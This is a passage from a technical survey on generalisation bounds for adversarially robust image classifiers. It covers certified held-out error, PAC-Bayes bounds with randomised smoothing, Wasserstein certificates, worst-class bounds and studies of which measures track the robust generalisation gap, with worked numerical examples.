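| 1,000 | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.8% | 57.8% |

Using 10,000 images to choose among a thousand models loosens the bound by only one percentage point. Training on those images loosens it much more, because training could have produced an enormous number of different models.

If the certificates come from randomised smoothing, each may be invalid with probability $\alpha$. At most a share $\alpha$ of the distribution can then receive a false certificate, so the developer subtracts $\alpha$ from the bound. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a bound of 58.8% becomes 58.7%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a smaller $\alpha$ requires more noisy copies of each image or leaves more robust images uncertified.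 With 100,000 copies, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the largest certifiable radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* applies the same step to certificates for random perturbations. Suppose 60% of a sample of 10,000 examples are certified, and each certified example resists a random perturbation with probability at least 90%. Then success is guaranteed on at least $0.9 \times 58.6\% \approx 52.8\%$ of randomly perturbed new examples. The figure is 58.6% instead of 58.8% because the paper uses the two-sided Hoeffding inequality. This is a bound on average error, not robust error.

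### Prediction sets under attack

A classifier can also return a set of labels that is likely to contain the correct one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from a calibration sample. The classifier scores every label, and the developer records the correct label's score for each of, say, 1,000 calibration images. The 100th lowest of these scores becomes the threshold, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores at least as high. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%.

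An attack on the new image breaks exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains how certificates restore the coverage guarantee. A smoothing certificate can bound how far an attack within the ball lowers the correct label's score. If the threshold is 0.30 and the attack can lower the score by at most 0.12, including every label that scores 0.18 or more restores the 90% guarantee but makes the sets larger.

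The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over images. It may be 99% for easy images and 60% for hard ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accepts a marginal guarantee in order to use "proxy" certificates, which take less computation.

### PAC-Bayes combined with smoothing

Held-out certification uses labelled images that could have gone into training. A bound computed from the training data needs no held-out images, but it must account for the network having been fitted to that data. Dziugaite and Roy computed such bounds for ordinary error in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a probability distribution over networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, and obtained error bounds below 100% for networks with millions of parameters. VC bounds are already vacuous on MNIST for a network with 72 units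 in its first hidden layer. That layer alone has $784 \times 72 = 56{,}448$ weights, almost as many as there are training images.

For robust error, a PAC-Bayes bound needs the average robust training error of networks drawn from the trained distribution $Q$, which nobody can compute exactly for large networks. In their 2024 paper, Mustafa and colleagues got around this by smoothing every network. They report the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks in an adversarial setting. Let $g_W$ be the smoothed version of the network with weights $W$. They bound

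$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\,\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_2 < R \text{ and } g_W(x')\neq y\big].$$

The attacker may choose $x'$ after seeing which network was drawn. The majority vote over $Q$ fails at $x'$ only if at least half of the networks fail there, so its robust error is at most twice the quantity above. The bound does not apply to any single network from $Q$.

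The calculation replaces the unknown robust loss with a larger one. A training image counts as an error for $W$ unless $g_W$ labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. If $q$ is the average of this loss over networks and training images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expression above is at most

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(q,\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

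Here $P$ is the distribution fixed in advance, and $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ is the largest error rate $p$ for which $q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is at most $c$. This form of the bound is at least as tight as the square-root version in the first section.

The algorithm estimates $q$ by drawing 300 networks from $Q$. For each network and image, it runs the smoothing certificate of Cohen and colleagues with 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000. Mustafa and colleagues trained the centre of $P$ on 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which left $n = 15{,}000$ for training $Q$ and computing the bound. As specified, the procedure therefore evaluates a network about 45 billion times. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

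A made-up example shows how much each step loosens the bound. Suppose that 40% of the network–image pairs count as errors and that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = 100$. As in the paper, each of the three confidence statements fails with probability at most 1%, so the result holds with 97% confidence.

| Step | Bound on error |
|---|---|
| Counted over 300 networks and 15,000 images | 40.0% |
| Allowing for false certificates ($\alpha = 0.001$) | 40.1% |
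| Allowing for the choice of 300 networks | 49.5% |
| Allowing for training on the 15,000 images | 55.5% |

The third step uses $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ with $c = \ln(200)/300$. The theorem in the paper's main text divides by $n$. It should divide by the number of networks, as the appendix version does, because all the networks are tested on the same images and only 300 draws are independent. With $n$, the final bound in the example would be 47.4%, about eight points too low. The main text also omits the small allowance for false certificates that an earlier workshop version included (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*).

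### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mustafa and colleagues plot their bounds against the attack radius $R$ without quoting values. The bounds are below 100% on both datasets and, by their account, barely exceed the certified error measured on test images. How tight they appear depends on which version of the theorem produced the curves, since the two versions can differ by several points. A bound only has to be below 100% to be non-vacuous, but one above 90% would be useless because guessing among ten classes gives 90% error.

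The radius at which the bounds become useless depends on the noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, they were useless for $R \ge 0.7$, largely because the number of noisy copies caps the certified radius. For 10,000 copies, the cap is about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.80. For a larger $R$, every image counts as an error, however robust the network is. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the cap is 1.6, but the bounds are worse for weak attacks because the images are noisier.

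The gap between training error and bound was about the same for the MNIST network, with 4.8 million parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network, with 41 million, which fits the formula because it does not contain the number of weights. For Gaussians $P$ and $Q$ with the same variance for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. With a variance of 0.01, which worked on CIFAR-10, a divergence of 100 allows the centre to move a Euclidean distance of only 1.4, or about 0.0002 per weight across 41 million weights.

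The spectral PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial training contain a product of layer norms and reached values in the billions. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that their bound avoids this because it bounds the average risk over random networks, which varies more smoothly with the weights than the risk of a single network.

Random weights can make a Euclidean attack more effective, however. The attack lowers the margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and adding noise makes $w$ longer on average. For a weight vector of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per weight nearly doubles the length, to about 1.94. Smoothing the inputs compensates by limiting how quickly each classifier's vote can change. On CIFAR-10, the certified error of smoothed networks was lower than the error PGD found on networks trained without smoothing. This comparison is conservative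 because a certificate overstates the robust error and PGD understates it.

Adversarial training lowered the certified training error without noticeably widening the gap. Removing the penalty on the divergence also lowered the training error, but made the bounds vacuous. The choice of $P$ mattered most. When Mustafa and colleagues fixed $P$ without using any data, the CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing.

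The CIFAR-10 bound is closer to held-out certification than the phrase "computed from training data" implies, because most of the learning takes place on the 70% of images that do not enter the bound. If $Q$ equals $P$, the divergence is zero and the other 15,000 images are a held-out sample. In the example above, the final bound would be 51.3% instead of 55.5%, with the same number of errors. Further training on those images improves the bound only if it lowers the certified error by more than about four points.

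### The Wasserstein certificate

A population bound can also cover attackers who change the whole data distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) starts from the observation that adversarial risk equals ordinary risk under a distribution in which every input has moved to its worst permitted position. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, allow any distribution in a neighbourhood of the original.

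They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other. In their experiments, moving an image from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\|x'-x\|_2^2$, and labels cannot change. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within average cost $\rho$ of the original $P_0$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the attacker can move every image by 0.5, as in the usual $\ell_2$ threat model, or move 1% of the images by 5 and leave the rest unchanged.

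To bound the loss in this ball, suppose that the attacker pays a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost. The most the attacker can gain from an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\phi_\gamma(x,y) = \sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

Wherever the attacker moves $x$, the loss there is at most $\phi_\gamma(x,y)$ plus $\gamma$ times the squared distance. Averaging over all images gives, for every distribution $P$ in the ball,

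$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma].$$

The best choice of $\gamma$ makes the two sides equal for the worst $P$. For example, with one data point at $x = 1$, the loss $\ell(x) = x^2/2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the attacker does best by moving the point to $4/3$. The squared distance moved is 0.111, and $\phi_\gamma = 0.889 - 0.222 = 0.667$. At $\rho = 0.111$ the certificate is $0.222 + 0.667 = 0.889$, which is exactly the loss at $4/3$. At $\rho = 0.25$ the same $\gamma$ gives a certificate of 1.167, slightly above the true worst case of 1.125.

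Computing $\phi_\gamma$ requires an exact maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee for ordinary networks. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a smooth loss, whose gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. If $\gamma$ exceeds $L/2$, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards. The expression in braces is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, but allows smooth activations such as ELU. The condition on $\gamma$ limits the guarantee to small perturbations, because a large $\gamma$ keeps the attacker close to the original image. In their MNIST experiment, the condition held for 98% of the training images.

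The step from the training data to the distribution is much weaker. The theorem adds an error term $\epsilon_n$ that holds for all networks in the class at once and grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. For a million parameters and 60,000 images, this factor alone is about 4. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots show that the certificate is almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training, but they omit the error term, so they do not show a valid population bound.

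Held-out data largely solve this problem. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does $\phi_\gamma$. For a network and a $\gamma$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality then replaces $\epsilon_n$ with 0.012 for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. The resulting bound on the loss is numerically useful and holds under any shift in the ball, provided the maximisation is exact for every image. Where the concavity condition fails, the developer can set $\phi_\gamma$ to its maximum of 1, which raises the bound by at most 0.02 if 2% of the images are affected.

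### Bounds for Bayesian regression and smoothed votes

Linear regression needs no smoothing or numerical search, because the worst perturbation has a formula. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study a model that keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors $\theta$ instead of a single estimate. An $\ell_2$ attacker with radius $r$ can shift the prediction $\theta^\top x$ by at most $r\|\theta\|_2$, so the worst squared error is

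$$\big(|y-\theta^\top x| + r\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

With an error of 0.5, a weight vector of length 2 and $r = 0.1$, an attack can raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this worst-case error instead of the ordinary one when they update the distribution over $\theta$. The resulting "robust posterior" gives less probability to long weight vectors, which are easier to attack.

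They prove PAC-Bayes certificates for both the ordinary and the robust posterior, with and without an attack at test time. The test radius may differ from the training radius, so the certificates also cover one simple kind of threat-model gap. They report non-trivial guarantees on real and synthetic data. The certificates bound a negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit, so there is no natural value at which they become vacuous. The certificates also assume that a linear model with Gaussian noise generated the labels, so they can't be applied to image classifiers.

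Two other bounds return to deep networks and spectral norms. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* analyses a vote over random weights and random input noise together. The first step adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

to the training error, which is 19 points for a divergence of 100, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. But like the spectral bound for adversarial training, this step allows only noise that hardly changes the network's scores, so large layer norms again lead to a large divergence. The final theorem expresses the divergence through spectral norms, up to an unspecified constant, so it gives no number for a real network. Its practical use is to motivate a penalty on spectral norms, which the paper reports improves certified robustness for little extra training time.

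An average over the distribution can hide poor accuracy on one class. A certified accuracy of 58.8% over ten equally common classes could mean 65% on nine of them and 3% on the tenth. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, address this by bounding the error on the worst class. They use the confusion matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of class $j$ that the classifier assigns to class $i$. They set the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to the error on one class. Their bound is a constant $\mu$, which depends on the number of classes, times the largest eigenvalue of this matrix on the training data, plus a term with the usual spectral norms. It applies to the smoothed classifier's error on unaltered images, and the certified radius of each image is calculated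 separately.

No fixed $\mu$ can work for every classifier. If a two-class classifier always predicts the first class, its error on the second is 100%, but the matrix has a single non-zero entry and its largest eigenvalue is zero. The spectral norm of the matrix does bound the worst-class error, which for ten classes is at most three times the norm. Jin and colleagues report that the eigenvalue closely tracks the worst-class error in practice, which is plausible when classes are confused in both directions.

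The remaining term is vacuous for CIFAR-10 because one step of the proof adds at least 1.7 with 5,000 training images per class and $\delta = 0.05$, even if the divergence is zero. The bound therefore cannot certify any class, but it led Jin and colleagues to penalise the largest eigenvalue during training. They report significantly better certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

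A developer who needs a guarantee for every class can use held-out images instead. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the ten classes, with a failure probability of 0.5% per class, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(200)/2000}$, or 5.1 points. If the verifier certifies 40% of the test images in the worst class, then with 95% confidence every class has a robust accuracy of at least 34.9%.

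## Diversity arguments and uniform convergence compared

Capacity bounds, such as the finite-set bound with its factor of $\log k$, get weaker as the attacker gains options. According to diversity arguments, such as the one by Qian and colleagues, more varied perturbations shrink the gap. These claims are compatible because they concern different changes. A capacity bound grows when the set $S(x)$ grows, because a classifier must then be right on more versions of each image to count as correct. In a diversity argument, $S(x)$ stays the same and the developer trains on a better selection of its members.

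### An example with 16 perturbations

For a class with VC dimension $d = 10$, $n = 50{,}000$ training images and $k$ permitted versions of each image, the capacity term is $\sqrt{d\ln k/n}$, up to constants.

| Versions used in training | Versions open to the attacker | Capacity term | Error that it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.024 | On all 16 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.033 | On all 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.017 | On the 4 trained versions only |

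Going from 16 versions to 256 multiplies the capacity term by only $\sqrt2$, because $\ln 256$ is twice $\ln 16$. A classical form of the bound with all its constants is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d\ln\frac{2enk}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)},$$

which rises from 14.7 to 16.1 percentage points for $\delta = 0.05$.

If the developer trains on only four of the 16 versions, the capacity term is smaller, but nothing limits the error on the other 12. Suppose the class contains one classifier that is right on every version and another that is right only on the four used in training. Both have zero training error, however many images the developer collects, so training may pick the second, whose robust error is 100%. Training on all 16 versions rules out the second classifier and raises the capacity term by 0.7 points. The error on the 12 untrained versions is an attack gap if the four were meant as a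 sample of the 16, and a threat-model gap if the developer never tried to cover the rest.

Random sampling works well when the set is this small, although it cannot cover the usual ball around a CIFAR-10 image. If the developer draws a new random four of the 16 versions on every pass over the data, the chance that a particular version never appears in 20 passes is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%.

A larger perturbation set weakens the bound, but the measured gap can grow or shrink. Enlarging $S(x)$ never lowers a fixed classifier's robust error on training or test images. Once the attacker can fool the classifier on every image, both errors are 100% and the gap is zero. *Concave Certificates* (2026) measured the difference between training and test accuracy for adversarially trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs at each attack radius. In many cases, the gap grew more and more slowly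 as the radius increased. The capacity term for an $\ell_\infty$ ball also grows this way, since a radius of $j$ brightness levels gives $k = (2j+1)^D$ and a term proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2j+1)}$.

The capacity term matched the effect of image size less well. It is also proportional to $\sqrt D$, so it predicts a fourfold increase in the gap from inputs with 196 pixels to inputs with 3,136, but the gap was larger for the smaller inputs. For Euclidean attacks, one reason could be that the same radius is a smaller fraction of a larger image's norm.

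### Coverage still needs a sample term

Four training versions can protect against all 16 if the classifier changes smoothly from one version to the next. The earlier covering argument works for margins as well as losses. If the margin is $L$-Lipschitz and every permitted version lies within $r$ of one of the $N$ trained versions, a margin above $Lr$ at all of these guarantees a positive margin on the whole of $S(x)$. Therefore

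$$R_S(f) \;\le\; \hat q + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat q$ is the share of training images for which at least one trained version has a margin of $Lr$ or less. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules that test whether the margin exceeds this threshold.

For example, suppose the 16 versions are rotations by 0, 2, 4, ..., 30 degrees, and the margin changes by at most 0.02 per degree.

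| Trained rotations | Farthest untrained rotation | Margin required | Capacity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 degrees | 24 degrees | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| 4, 12, 20, 28 degrees | 4 degrees | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| All 16 | none | 0 | 0.024 |

Spreading out the four rotations cuts the required margin to a sixth. A network with a margin of 0.1 on all its training images has $\hat q = 0$ with the spread-out rotations, but $\hat q$ could be 100% with the crowded ones. The capacity term is the same for both because it accounts for having only 50,000 images, which the choice of rotations doesn't change. Diversity therefore supplements a capacity bound. When training covers every version, $r$ is zero and the inequality reduces to the finite-set bound.

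Smoothness also reduces the capacity term when $S(x)$ is very large, because a coarse grid can replace the full set. With $d = 10$, the term for the usual CIFAR-10 ball is 1.32, which is vacuous. A grid with $r = \varepsilon/2$ has $2^{3072}$ points and lowers the term to 0.65, but no developer could check that the margin exceeds $L\varepsilon/2$ at every grid point, as the bound then requires.

A classifier can also be smooth between different images. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) derives bounds from the property that the error on a test example is close to the error on a similar training example. Suppose that $K$ cells cover all possible examples and that the loss, which lies between 0 and 1, differs by at most $a$ between a training example and anything else in its cell. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is then at most

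$$a + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The square root is again a sample term, because new images may fall in cells with few or no training images even when the classifier is perfectly smooth. With 1,000 cells, 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is 0.17. It exceeds 1 with more than about 36,000 cells, and splitting each pixel's range in half already gives $2^{3072}$ cells.

The published diversity results also depend on sample size. All three terms of Tian and Mao's local-dispersion bound contain $1/\sqrt n$. A bound for new images must also account for the finite sample, whatever measure of diversity Qian and colleagues use.

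### The approaches side by side

The main bounds on robust error differ in what they assume about the attacker and in whether anyone can compute them for a real network.

| Approach | Assumption about the attacker | Quantity bounded | What must be measured | Computable for a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | Stays within $S$ | Sample gap | Robust training margins, weight norms | Yes, but far above 100% |
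| Bagging | Stays within $S$ | Robust error of a vote | VC dimension, exact robust training error | Far above 100% |
| Diverse samples | Stays within $S$ | Loss that the samples miss | Covering radius, smoothness of the loss | Only if $S$ has few dimensions |
| Variation | Uses $T$, linked to $S$ by an expansion function | Threat-model gap | Variation on $S$, expansion function | Estimates only |
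| Certified held-out images | Stays within $S$ | Robust error | Share of new labelled images certified | Yes, within 1.2 points for 10,000 images |
| PAC-Bayes with smoothing | Euclidean change below $R$ | Average robust error of random networks | Certified training error, divergence | Yes, below 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Wasserstein certificate | Limited average shift of the data | Highest expected loss | Exact penalised maximum on new images | Yes, for smooth networks and small shifts |

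The approaches that give informative bounds for real image classifiers all use an exact result for each image, either a certificate or an exact maximum. The others must bound the behaviour of a whole class of networks between or beyond the training examples, which adds a very large term to the bound for deep networks.

Most of these bounds also do not account for how training proceeds. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) is an exception. It models adversarial training as a dynamical system and follows the mean and covariance of a distribution over the weights at each step. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds change during training, so they can in principle be compared with the course of robust overfitting.

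### Which measures track the robust gap

A bound that is too large by a factor of a billion could still rank networks correctly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested this on 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They varied eight training choices:

- the architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two Wide ResNets)
- the training method (ordinary training, PGD, TRADES or MART, another form of adversarial training)
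- the number of attack steps (1 or 10)
- the optimiser
- the batch size
- data augmentation
- additional training data
- early stopping

The gap under PGD-10 ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than 65% of test images.

Kim and colleagues computed 17 measures on the training images, and eight of them a second time on attacked copies. They compared each measure with the gap by Kendall's rank correlation. Over all pairs of networks,

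$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If there are no ties, $\tau = 0.79$ means that the measure and the gap order about 90% of pairs the same way, and $\tau = 0$ means that they do so for half, as expected by chance. The table shows a selection.

| Measure on the training data | $\tau$ with robust gap | $\tau$ with robust test accuracy |
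|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Path norm (computed from squared weights) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Sharpness of the loss around the weights | −0.07 | 0.18 |
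| Boundary thickness (an extended margin) | −0.02 | 0.32 |

The product of spectral norms, the main factor in the PAC-Bayes bound of Xiao and colleagues, hardly tracks the gap on its own. Kim and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two under any condition they tried. The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in the covering-number bound, does better when the architecture is fixed, with $\tau$ rising from 0.18 to 0.37. Its logarithm ranges from about 50 to 100 for the ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for one of the Wide ResNets, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects network size. The full bounds also divide by the margin, which could change the ranking.

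The two highest correlations are less informative than they look. The gap is calculated partly from robust training accuracy, and a high margin on attacked training images largely means that this accuracy is high. Across these networks, training accuracy varied from 0 to 100% and test accuracy only from 0 to 65%, so any measure of training fit would correlate with the gap. A higher margin on these images also correlates with higher robust test accuracy, so a developer who chose the network with the smallest predicted gap would often get a less robust one.

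Kim and colleagues conclude that raising the margin beyond some point harms robust generalisation. A scatter plot supports this better than the correlations do. Test robustness was high where the average cross-entropy on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, equivalent to a typical probability of 37% to 61% for the correct class. The robust generalisation gap was larger at lower cross-entropy.

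To remove the influence of training fit, they also grouped networks with nearly the same cross-entropy on attacked images. Within these groups, the size of the input gradient had the strongest remaining correlation with the gap ($\tau = -0.35$). In about 68% of pairs, the network with the larger gradient had the smaller gap. The smoothness arguments above might suggest the opposite, since a flatter loss gives a smaller upper bound on the gap. The result does not refute them, because one network can have a smaller bound than another and still have a larger gap.

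The results also depend on which networks are compared. Earlier researchers had proposed boundary thickness as a predictor after comparing only networks trained with PGD. Kim and colleagues confirmed that it works well for those networks, but found that it failed once they included TRADES and MART networks. When they kept only networks with a cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked images, $\tau$ changed from −0.02 to −0.50 for boundary thickness and from 0.35 to 0.63 for path norm.

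They also checked these results on more than 100 published networks from *RobustBench*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin measures and the input gradient again correlated with the gap on all three datasets. Path norm's correlation with the gap was $\tau = 0.09$ on CIFAR-100, but 0.55 among networks of the same architecture.

None of the 17 measures quantifies perturbation diversity. The closest ones measure how much the network's output changes under attack or how thick its decision boundary is, and neither measures how widely the training perturbations spread over $S(x)$. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against Qian and colleagues' claim. Tian and Mao did measure spread, but they tracked it during training on four datasets rather than comparing it across many differently trained networks.

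### What a correlation can and cannot show

A high $\tau$ can help a developer choose between networks if they resemble the ones in the study. It does not measure how large the gap is, because multiplying a measure by any positive constant leaves every ranking unchanged.

Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures on ordinarily trained networks. No measure worked in all conditions, though some had low error in 90% of them. Kim and colleagues likewise report large standard deviations when they vary one training choice at a time, but part of this spread is due to group size. When only the number of attack steps changes, each group contains two networks, so every $\tau$ is 1 or −1, and an average near zero implies a standard deviation near 1.

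A measure may also change when the network's behaviour does not. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves every prediction the same, but can greatly change the distance of the weights from their starting values. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) recommends testing for such problems and argues that a measure should share the network's invariances. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a cause of generalisation.

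Even a stable correlation would not show that changing the measure changes the gap. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) infers from the correlations of Kim and colleagues that increasing the margin beyond a threshold may degrade robust generalisation. Longer training could produce the same pattern by raising the margin and the gap separately. Testing the causal claim would require changing the margin directly while keeping training length and the other choices fixed.

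More recent studies predict a different quantity. *Complexity Matters* (2024) relates robustness itself, rather than the generalisation gap, to effective dimensionality, a measure of complexity that depends on both the network and its data. It reports a nearly linear relationship across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with less complex networks being more robust.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) ranks measures by how well they predict errors on corrupted and perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. One of its two targets excludes training accuracy and measures only the loss of accuracy on shifted test images. This avoids the problem with the margin measures above, and it resembles a threat-model gap. But an attacker does not choose standard corruptions such as noise and blur, so a measure that predicts errors on them well may still fail to predict robust error.

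Kim and colleagues measured every gap with PGD-10, so their gaps also include differences in attack gap. These differences could confound a test of diversity, because varied training perturbations could affect how well PGD works against the trained network. Training fit is another confounder, since dispersion and the robust gap both rise late in training as robust training error falls. A large test of diversity would need to compare networks with the same robust training error and use a stronger attack on both training and test images.
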